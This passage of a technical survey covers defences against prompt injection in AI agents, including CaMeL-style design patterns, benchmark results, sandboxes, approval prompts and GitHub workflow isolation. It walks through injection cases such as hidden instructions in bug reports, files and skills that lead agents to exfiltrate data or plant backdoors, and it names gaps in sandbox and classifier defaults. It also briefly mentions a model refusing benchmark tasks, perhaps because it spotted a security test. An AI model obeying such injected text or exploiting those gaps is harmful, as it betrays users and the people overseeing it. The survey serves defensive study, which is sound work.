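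The hidden instruction could instead ask for a backdoor in `src/open.py`. That file and the bug report are both public, so the fix is public too, and the interpreter opens the pull request. A stricter policy could block any change influenced by an outsider's text, but it would also block every legitimate fix, since those depend on the bug report too, so the developer still has to review the code.

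### The six patterns

CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern, one of the six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The simpler patterns give up more flexibility, but they are easier to build and reason about.

| Pattern | How it works | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results cannot influence the model | The agent cannot react to what it finds |
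| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Untrusted data cannot add a tool call | The agent cannot add steps later, and an attacker can still alter what a call contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which a later step combines with the others | A malicious document cannot affect how the agent reads the others | The final step loses the detail in the documents, and a document can still misrepresent itself |
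| Dual model | A model without tools reads the untrusted text, and the planner handles its answers by name only | Untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses the actions | The planner cannot adapt to the text, and the answers may be false |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which can call models without tools | Untrusted data cannot add code to the program | The program has to anticipate every situation |
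| Context-minimisation | The harness deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | The deleted message cannot directly influence the final answer | The answer cannot use details that the query left out |

Context-minimisation deals with attacks in the user's own message, which most of the other patterns treat as trusted. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the chatbot turns the message into a search of current offers and then deletes the message from its context, the customer's argument is not part of the input to the model that writes the reply.

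Map-reduce suits the recruiter's system in David C's example. A separate model could read each CV and fill in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and ordinary code could then rank the candidates. An instruction hidden in a CV could still get the model to exaggerate that candidate's experience, but it couldn't make the system reject everyone else. A dishonest candidate could exaggerate without any injection, so they would gain little from the attack.

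### What AgentDojo measures

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the Progent and AgenTRIM results. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and later versions have more than 900. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that each security test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text is placed where a stranger's text could plausibly appear, such as in an email or a file. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attack.

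The original attacks were relatively simple and did not adapt to the defence. This limitation matters less for CaMeL than for a filter or a trained model, because injected text, however it is worded, cannot add a call to a program that the planner has already written. For designs like CaMeL, the number of ordinary tasks the agent can still complete is often more revealing than the attack success rate.

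### How much usefulness do these designs cost?

Several research groups reran CaMeL in 2026. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) used the original benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each running CaMeL. They switched the policies off, so their figures show the effect of the fixed program without the checks on labels.

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Source |
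|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

Hu and colleagues gave the planner fewer attempts than usual to save money. They report the original paper's result as about 35% of tasks. The completion rates for Fable 5 exclude 52 of the 97 tasks, which the model refused even without an attack, perhaps because it detected features of a security test.

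CaMeL reduces task completion less with better models. The reduction was 34 to 40 percentage points on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 7 to 13 points on the two newest models, which are better at writing a program without seeing the data. The improvement is uneven, though, and on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost about 5 points and Fable 5 lost 21. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test the design made it less useful without any measurable gain in security. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is that a more capable attacker may succeed where the benchmark's fixed attacks failed.

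Switching the policies on causes a larger drop in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of them with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. No attack succeeded in any completed run with the policies on, but many ordinary tasks became impossible. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The website is untrusted, so a strict policy blocks the payment.

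Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, which lets the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data when it writes the program. In the example, the planner could approve the friend's account number before any part of the agent has read the website. Randori also runs each program in a simulation first, so that the planner can correct its mistakes without seeing real data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

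These designs also make agents slower. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's "substantial runtime overhead" to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model.

### When the user asks the agent to obey a file

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two attacks recorded as successful in the original CaMeL tests was of the same kind. In the other, the agent had quoted a hotel review, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

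Information-flow control handles the payment attack poorly, because the user has told the agent to follow the file. The interpreter can either block all payments based on untrusted files, including legitimate ones, or allow them and rely on someone noticing a false request.

In a similar task, the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could call any of its tools according to the file's instructions, so the attacker's text could determine any action without ever reaching the planner. This happened with the policies off, and it shows that planning first provides little protection if the plan is to follow whatever instructions the file contains.

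Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 banking attacks by what would stop them. Of these, 97 need a tool call that no sensible program for the user's task would contain, so committing to the program in advance is normally enough. In the other 47, the program already contains a call that the attacker could misuse, so stopping the attack depends on the policies or on the quarantined model resisting it.

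### Mistakes in policies, labels and answers

Someone has to write the policies and label the data. This is manageable for a bank's assistant with eleven tools, as in AgentDojo, but harder for a general assistant. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL also assumes the agent's tools have clear meanings, and a browser agent's clicks don't.

Labels can also miss information that leaks through the structure of a program. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when the program changes it because of a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason. An unlabeled variable can therefore reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the interpreter treat the value as trusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a related leak,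 in which a program chooses between two actions according to the quarantined model's answer, and the choice reveals a secret. An attacker cannot write the program, so they can exploit such a leak only if a user's request happens to produce a program with the necessary structure. Mathematical proofs can rule out errors in the tracking itself, and Garby and colleagues proved that their own interpreter follows its rules.

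Splitting a job among several agents creates another way for untrusted text to steer actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL without policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent kept this text from its own planner but included it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

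Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents pass instructions and data separately and having the interpreter refuse any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack in their tests succeeded after that. The change lowered GPT-5.5's task completion by another 7 percentage points but did not lower Fable 5's.

Even a perfectly tracked value can be wrong. In several of the maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the machine or dates the user had named, so it returned data for something similar. The main program, which had been written beforehand, treated the data as correct. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could cause the same kind of error by supplying false text.

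### Why debugging is harder

A programmer fixing a bug reads the report, tries something, looks at the error message and decides what to do next. A program written in advance cannot do this well, because the useful next step depends on untrusted text that the planner must not see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) offers a partial solution for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with many branches before it has seen the screen, and a quarantined model then describes the screen so that the program can select a branch. An attacker who controls part of the screen may still influence that selection, and the planner cannot foresee every error message.

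Another solution, Microsoft's FIDES, hides untrusted text from the planner but can pass on restricted answers, such as yes or no. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes the design, reports only a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. But a yes or no answer may not be enough to explain a bug.

Hu and colleagues allow short hints instead. Their system, Twin Agent, has an Explore Agent that reads the bug report and a Safe Agent that runs commands but never sees the report. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, such as the name of a function to examine. A separate model checks the hint for signs of an attack.

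The test used GPT-5.2 and 232 real software bugs. Instructions added to the bug reports told the agent to delete a file or write a code to a new file.

| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Complete separation, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

With complete separation, the agent could not fix anything because it never learned what was wrong. Twin Agent lost no usefulness, but it cost about twice as much to run and has no formal guarantee. It assumes that nobody can write an attack that fits in 100 characters, gets past the detector and fools the Safe Agent. When Hu and colleagues designed attacks specifically for Twin Agent, 11 of 232 succeeded. None of the 11 worked again when each was tried five more times, so chance played a large part, but an attacker may need only one success. The Safe Agent also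 reads the repository and the output of its commands directly, so an instruction hidden there would bypass the hints.

### Tracking what a shell command reads

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to the shell and lets the agent change its plan as it goes. The prototype, which came mainly from Microsoft, runs each command in a sandbox rather than predicting its effects. It records which files and websites the command reads and combines their labels with the labels of everything the agent has already read. It holds back file changes until the command has finished and checks network requests before they leave the computer. A person has to approve any effect that would break a rule.

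In the tests, Flowsh allowed a command to send data only if everything that had influenced the command was trusted or the recipient was permitted to read the data. An agent that had read the outsider's bug report and the settings file therefore could not upload anything to the outsider's server without approval. The agent could still edit ordinary source files in its working folder, so Flowsh would not stop it from adding a backdoor.

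Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. They tested both with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of shell work. A simulated reviewer answered every approval request correctly.

| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh | Flowsh with nobody to approve |
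|---|---|---|---|
| Office and research tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 | None |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% | 61.8% |
| Approvals per completed task | 9.7 | 0.4 | None |

Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks when it ran without a reviewer. This is stronger evidence than the AgentDojo results because the test assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model's output once the attacker's text reached the model. A better attack might have exploited a bug in Flowsh or a gap in its rules, but it could not have given the attacker more control over the model. Without a reviewer, however, Flowsh completed only 12 of the 33 runs of office and research tasks that involved untrusted data, compared with all 18 runs that used only trusted data. Tasks also took 17% to 34% longer than in the permissive sandbox.

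Most coding work involves some untrusted text, so people would still have to approve some actions. They would see far fewer requests and might read them more carefully, but Kim and colleagues have not tested this with real reviewers.

### Are these designs in use?

CaMeL, Randori, Twin Agent and Flowsh are research systems, and none of these studies describes a commercial agent that runs on one of them. Microsoft has published fides-gateway, a component that labels the data that tools return. Kim and colleagues built a prototype harness with GitHub's Copilot development kit and used fides-gateway in it. The isolated judge in Google Chrome uses part of the dual-model idea, but the model that proposes actions still reads web pages.

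The simplest patterns may be more common than published accounts suggest, because they need no special software. For example, a shop's chatbot that can only choose which of five help pages to show a customer uses the action-selector pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for specific jobs like this, and think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

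## How do teams restrict a coding agent on a developer's computer?

A coding agent needs a shell to build, test and search a program, whereas a chatbot that shows help pages can manage with five fixed actions. Many of the agent's commands run code that it has just written or downloaded, often after reading text from outsiders. Unless the developer restricts the agent, those commands run under the developer's account, with access to the same files and saved logins.

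Add-ons bring in more outside text and code. One kind is a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that prepares an agent for a particular job. In *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tool checked 68,312 publicly available skills and found that 6,590, nearly 10%, did things the user's request did not allow or require. One skill for tracking hours of focused work also told the agent to collect the computer's network settings and command history and send them out.

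### Instructions, rules and scripts

Many projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness adds to the model's input. A developer might use it to tell the agent never to push changes (upload them to the hosting service). The model will usually comply, but nothing stops it from pushing if it misreads the instruction or follows an injected one. A restriction that the developer types during a session is only a little stronger. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier blocks actions that the developer has ruled out, but Anthropic warns that the restriction can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

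Before running a command, the harness checks it against pattern-based rules that deny commands, allow them or require approval. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example from the company's own set-up, which lets agents view and list pull requests without approval. Such rules suit simple, predictable commands.

Rules that allow or block specific commands work badly when many different commands can have the same effect. Claude Code checks for uses of `rm`, the command that deletes files, on important folders such as the developer's home directory. The check looks inside nested commands and short scripts, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can miss some `rm` commands and that other commands can delete the same folders. A developer can also weaken the rules by accident, for example by allowing every command that begins with `python`, which lets the agent run any Python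 program it writes.

Some products can run a team's own script, called a hook, before each tool call. A hook can do more than match a pattern; for example, it could look up whether a repository is public before letting the agent push to it. The harness enforces the hook's decision, but the text of a command such as `npm test` still doesn't show what the test files will do. The team also has to protect the hook from the agent. Claude Code runs hooks with the developer's full access, so an agent that could rewrite one could do anything the developer can. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to the project's hooks folder.

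### Operating-system sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a command can do while it runs, and applies the same limits to every program the command starts. Zed's *Sandboxing*, a guide for users of the Zed code editor, points out that these limits don't depend on the agent following instructions. If a harmless-looking command such as `npm test` runs malicious test code that tries to write outside the project, the operating system blocks the write.

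A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Anthropic explains that an agent with an open network connection could send out the developer's SSH keys, which can be used to log in to other computers. An agent that could write to any file could plant code in the system to get network access.

In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against a list of permitted sites. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a command sends to a permitted site. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad site such as `github.com` can create a way to steal data. In the bug report example, an agent allowed to contact the code-hosting service could upload files to the outsider's repository there. A program may also be able to disguise which site it is contacting.

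Sandbox coverage varies by product. OpenAI applies the Codex sandbox to shell commands and the agent's built-in file operations. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while its file and web tools, hooks and local MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol) run outside it. A sandbox setting that hides a file from shell commands therefore doesn't hide it from Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files. The University of Vermont recommends that administrators set a deny rule for files Claude Code should never touch, because users can loosen the sandbox's own read settings.

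Claude Code's sandbox also has two defaults that weaken it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside, and an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a Linux computer lacks a required program, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. A team can change both settings.

Strict sandboxes can interfere with ordinary work. Docker, a common program for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. On Google's developer forum, a user of its coding product Antigravity described a similar problem in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*. The sandbox blocked every file on the project's Git ignore list, including the Python installation the program needed. One of the user's workarounds was to disable the ignore list, which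 also removed protection for any private files on it.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container or virtual machine can put the whole agent, including its file tools and hooks, behind one boundary. A virtual machine is generally harder to escape because it runs its own operating system core, while a container shares the computer's. Anthropic considers its shell sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine.

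The boundary doesn't protect anything the developer puts inside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex's own sandbox is switched off inside a container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials.

The agent's work also has to leave the container eventually. Docker's sandboxes for agents can give an agent direct access to the project folder, including build scripts and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. If a manipulated agent adds malicious code to one of these scripts, the developer may later run it outside the container with full access. The same can happen with an operating-system sandbox, although Claude Code and Codex both block changes to a project's Git hooks.

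### Proxies that hold the credentials

Claude Code can "mask" a credential from the agent by giving sandboxed commands a placeholder. When a command sends a request to a site that the developer has approved for that credential, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential. A manipulated agent that tries to print or publish the credential reveals only the placeholder.

The proxy has to decrypt the request to make the replacement, which requires an experimental setting. Anthropic also describes a risky default for files that are only partly secret. The developer writes a pattern to mark the secret part, but commands can read the real file if the pattern matches nothing.

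Masking hides a token but doesn't reduce the access it grants. If the token in the example covered all 41 repositories, the proxy would add it to requests for the private ones too.

### What the leading products allow by default

The table describes agents that run on the developer's computer, not the versions that run on the companies' servers. It draws on documentation from November 2026 for Claude Code and Cursor, and from June and September for Codex. The last row covers the Gemini agent in Android Studio, Google's program for writing phone apps.

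| Product | Files | Network | Approvals | Skipping approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reads and edits project files; asks before its file tools first read elsewhere; shell sandbox off | No fixed limit on shell commands | Classifier reviews most other actions | `bypassPermissions` turns off the classifier and most prompts; deny rules still apply |
| Codex | Edits only the project and temporary folders; sandbox on | Off for shell commands | Asks the user before going beyond these limits | `--yolo` turns off approvals and the sandbox |
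| Cursor | Sandboxed commands write only to the project and temporary folders; reads outside the project allowed | Built-in list of sites for sandboxed commands | Classifier reviews calls outside the sandbox | "Run Everything" turns off the classifier and the sandbox |
| Gemini in Android Studio | Asks before reading or changing files | Asks before using Google Search or other sites | Asks the user for each new permission | User can choose "Always allow" for a permission |

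Codex has the strictest default for the network. Cursor's *Run Modes* includes `github.com` in its built-in list of sites, although Anthropic uses it as the example of a site that could help an attacker steal data. Claude Code relies most on a model's judgement, since its sandbox is off and auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, still recommends asking the user for most tasks. Users of OpenAI's desktop app have to enable automatic review or full access in the settings before either appears in the menu.

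Cursor's documentation is inconsistent about the default run mode, so a team should check the setting in the program itself. According to *Run Modes*, the classifier-based mode became the recommended default in May 2026, but *Agent Security* states that terminal commands need the user's approval. It also calls the modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

Google's main coding product is now Antigravity. In May 2026, Lin reported in *Using Google's New AI Command-Line Assistant* that its command-line version would replace Gemini CLI in June. A reply on Google's forum, *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, explains that to remove the remaining approval prompts, the user has to choose full access, set commands to "Always Proceed", and permit all websites and all commands outside the sandbox. In Codex, one option removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

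In Codex, developers can turn off approval prompts with `--ask-for-approval never` and still keep whatever sandbox they have chosen. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends using `bypassPermissions` only in an isolated environment without internet access.

### Do developers read the approval prompts?

The best evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, whose users approved 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably safe, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic published the data in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own classifier, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly.

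A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them it was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

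Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), only slightly more than auto mode alone. But the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects.

Anthropic also found that many people had already loosened their settings:

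- In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that are nearly as broad.
- 62% had used `bypassPermissions` or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

Sandboxing can reduce prompts while still requiring approval for risky actions, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits don't need approval. Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in its own testing, according to Claude Almanac, a third-party collection of material about Claude. The reduction on a particular project will depend on how often its commands need access outside the sandbox.

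### Should a classifier approve actions instead?

These results complicate OWASP's advice not to let a language model decide whether an action is allowed. A classifier is a poor substitute for a well-designed rule, but many developers have rules that allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows every Python command, and sends the commands they covered to the classifier.

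Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

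Trajectory Labs' injection tests, which Anthropic commissioned, also included Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. The classifier may not account for the whole difference, because automatic review normally works alongside the sandbox, which full access removes. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so Anthropic's classifier had few attacks left to block.

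The classifiers also differ in what they read. When Claude Code runs its own classifier, it excludes tool results from the input, much as Google isolates Chrome's judge from web pages. Cursor's classifier can read files, including a script that a command is about to run. This access lets it detect more but exposes it to injected instructions.

A more serious problem arises when the classifier can approve exceptions to the sandbox. In auto mode, Claude can list the sites a command needs, and the classifier can approve access to them for that command. It can also approve a retry outside the sandbox. The operating system still enforces the sandbox's limits, but a model decides when to relax them. Claude Code's `strictAllowlist` setting blocks every site that is not already on the allowlist, and turning off `allowUnsandboxedCommands` prevents retries outside the sandbox. With both changes, a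 dangerous command that the classifier misses still can't access anything the sandbox forbids.

OpenAI uses automatic review for its own staff, but administrators set limits that users cannot override. Codex may run only in its read-only or project-editing sandbox, can search only OpenAI's stored copies of web pages, and needs approval to contact unfamiliar sites. OpenAI keeps login credentials in the operating system's secure store instead of an ordinary file.

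### A control plane made of ordinary code

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, rejects the use of one unpredictable model to control another. The paper presents Rel(AI)Build, which manages the files that define a team's agents, including their instructions and permitted tools. It assigns each agent to one of five tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | Can change files | Has a shell |
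|---|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | Exploring and reviewing code | No | No |
| `scribe` | Writing documentation and scanning | Only in listed folders | No |
| `operations` | Git, builds and deployment | Yes | Yes |
| `specialist` | Coding and analysis | Yes | Yes |
| `orchestrator` | Coordinating the work | Yes | Yes |

When a developer installs an agent, ordinary code compares a fingerprint of the agent's definition with the approved one, searches the definition for credentials, and checks that the agent's tools fit its tier. If a `readonly` agent's tools include a shell, the installation stops with an error. After installation, a hook compares each shell command from agents in every tier with patterns from known attacks, such as downloading a script and running it immediately.

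Madatha tested the checks with 10 altered files, 15 agents that requested too many tools and 20 forbidden strings, and the system caught all of them. Madatha acknowledges that these tests show only that the checks recognise examples written to trigger them. They don't measure how well the system would work against a real attacker or whether it would slow developers down.

The install checks could stop someone from quietly giving an agent more tools, but they do little to limit an agent once it has a shell. An agent in the `specialist` tier can write and run a program that does what its listed tools cannot, and many such programs will not match the attack patterns. Some coding products also ignore the tool lists that Rel(AI)Build produces. A team would still need an operating-system sandbox or a container.

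Madatha also surveyed 10,008 public repositories, which contained 6,145 agent configuration files. Of these, 31 (0.5%) declared explicit permissions, compared with 33% of the files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds. Madatha treats the 0.5% as a rough indication because the software that searched for permissions was unreliable. The survey also misses settings that developers keep outside a repository, which may restrict their agents more or less than the public files do.

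The survey's main finding is that 10.1% of configuration files were exact copies of files in other repositories. Madatha presents this as evidence that teams share agent settings without tracking where they came from, but about 80% of the files counted were for GitHub Actions, so the figure doesn't show how often teams copy agent settings. More direct evidence that teams neglect these settings is that 58% of the agent files had never changed after their first version, although many were only a few months old.

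### A configuration for the bug report example

If the developer in the bug report example uses Claude Code, they could save these settings as `bugfix.json` and start the agent with `claude --settings bugfix.json`. JSON doesn't allow comments, so they would first have to delete each `//` and the text after it.

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "acceptEdits",        // edit project files without asking
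    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true,  // hide SSH keys, logins
    "allow": [
      "mcp__acme__read_report",          // fetch one bug report
      "mcp__acme__open_pull_request"     // has its own approval screen
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Read(./config/settings.env)",     // hide the password file
      "WebFetch", "WebSearch"            // turn off the web tools
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
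    "enabled": true,                     // off by default
    "failIfUnavailable": true,           // no sandbox, no session
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,   // no retries outside the sandbox
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": [],              // shell commands reach no websites
      "strictAllowlist": true            // refuse new sites without asking
    }
  }
}
```

The two tools in the `allow` list belong to a small program that runs outside the sandbox. The `open_pull_request` tool gets its token from the vault and requests approval itself, so Claude Code doesn't need to. The `Read` rule applies to the built-in file tool and to sandboxed commands. The developer should install the project's components beforehand, because the agent cannot download them. The developer should also start Claude Code from a terminal with no tokens in its environment, because shell commands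 can read them.

When a developer uses the `--settings` option to turn off retries outside the sandbox, Claude Code ignores any settings in the repository that would loosen the sandbox. If the same lines were in the developer's personal settings file, the repository's settings could still let some commands run outside the sandbox.

If the hidden instruction now leads the model to try to download a private repository, the download fails because the shell has no token and no connection to the hosting service. The model could still put a backdoor in `src/open.py`, which would run with the developer's full access if they tested the fix in an ordinary terminal. They should read the changes first, or test the program in a sandbox too.

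## How do teams restrict coding agents in shared repositories and build pipelines?

A developer who runs a coding agent on their own computer decides when to start it and can watch it work. Many teams also run agents on a server, where a new bug report or pull request can start one automatically. An outsider may then be able to both start the agent and write the text it reads, with nobody there to answer an approval prompt. The server may also hold the keys for publishing the program or deploying it for customers to use.

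These agents usually run in a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that build, test and release a program. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, a workflow file lists the events that start a run and the jobs in it, and sets the permissions of the temporary token that each job receives. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to Anthropic's component for running Claude Code, 2,200 to OpenAI's for Codex, and 1,600 to Google's for Gemini CLI.

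### Who can start the agent?

Most ready-made components for AI-assisted workflows leave it to whoever writes the workflow to decide who may start them. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that only 21 of the 1,033 components they examined had an explicit setting for this, as reported in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They also analysed 13,392 workflows that use such components and confirmed 496 cases in which an outsider could influence what a workflow did with its own permissions. In 429 of these, the attacker's text could arrive in the title or body of an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request.

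In 419 of the 496 cases, the outsider's influence reached a later script through the model's output. In OpenAI's public repository for Codex, for example, one job asked the model to choose labels for each new issue, and a second job applied whatever labels the model returned. A wrong label can do harm because some projects use labels to start other workflows. Moving the write permission to a second job therefore helps only if that job checks the model's output. Wang and colleagues recommend accepting only values from a fixed list or in a strictly defined format. Many of the vulnerable workflows instead relied on telling the model to ignore injected instructions.

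Limiting who can start the agent doesn't make an outsider's report safe for it to read. Isbarov and colleagues point out that requiring a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) to approve each run prevents an attack only when the maintainer refuses. An approved run is as exposed as one that needed no approval.

### A read-only agent and a separate job that writes

GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview in June. A team writes a file with settings at the top and a task described in plain English, and a compiler turns it into an Actions workflow. By default, everything in an Actions run shares the same access, so a manipulated agent could read credentials on the machine. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows assuming that the agent will try to read them (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026).

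According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent's job has only minimal read permissions. To change anything on GitHub, the agent records a request through a component called safe outputs. Separate jobs with specific write permissions then carry out the permitted requests. The earlier `open_pull_request` tool followed the same sequence of proposal, check and execution, but here the job with the write credential starts only after the agent has stopped.

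Suppose the `acme/photo-sorter` repository is on GitHub and the developer adds this workflow:

```
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]            # start when someone labels a report
permissions:
  contents: read                # the agent's job can read the code
  issues: read                  # and the reports, but change neither
engine: claude
network:
  allowed: [defaults, python]   # basic services and Python packages
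safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1                      # one pull request per run
    draft: true                 # the agent cannot change this
    max-patch-files: 10         # the default is 100
---
Fix the bug described in the issue and add a test for it.
```

When the developer labels the outsider's bug report, the run goes through four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Credentials |
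|---|---|---|
| Activation | Code checks the role of whoever started the run and cleans up the report's text | Temporary Actions token |
| Agent | The agent edits a copy of the code, runs tests and requests a pull request | None in the agent's container; a separate component reads GitHub with a read-only token, and a proxy holds the Anthropic key |
| Threat detection | A second model examines the changes, the request and the original task, and can stop the run | Access to the model, but no write permission |
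| Safe output | Code checks the request, puts the changes on a new branch and opens a draft pull request | Token with `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write` |

The clean-up in the first stage disables HTML tags and removes links to unapproved sites, but it can't detect an attack written in ordinary sentences. If the hidden instruction gets through and the model tries to fetch a private repository, the download fails because reading other repositories requires an extra credential that the developer hasn't supplied. The agent also works on a fresh copy of the public repository, so it can't leak the stray settings file on the developer's computer.

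The last job enforces fixed limits on the pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that, by default, the job blocks changes to software dependency lists, agent instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, and top-level folders whose names begin with a dot. One such folder, `.github`, holds the workflow files, and an attacker who could change them might give the next run more authority. These rules don't block a backdoor in `src/open.py`, so unless the detection model notices it, the backdoor will be included in a draft pull request.

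Carelessly configured credentials can undermine this design. GitHub's *Authentication* describes how the system can create short-lived tokens with only the permissions each write operation needs. However, if a team has stored a broad personal token as `GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN`, the system uses it instead of the default Actions token unless the workflow specifies another token. The model key also needs a spending limit, because code in the agent's container may be able to send requests through the proxy even though it can't read the key.

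An agent without write permission can still leak data if it can read too much. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a July 2026 demonstration in which the agent could read private repositories and request a public comment.

Teams can also loosen the separation. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists an experimental option that automatically merges pull requests after they pass the configured checks. GitHub warns that successfully requesting a review doesn't prove that the repository requires human approval.

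### What do simpler restrictions achieve?

Many teams run an agent directly in an ordinary Actions workflow, without GitHub's staged design. Isbarov and colleagues tested several restrictions for this setup on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories, using five ordinary review tasks and nine attacks in outsiders' pull requests.

| Restriction | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that worked |
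|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the repository token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Limit the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
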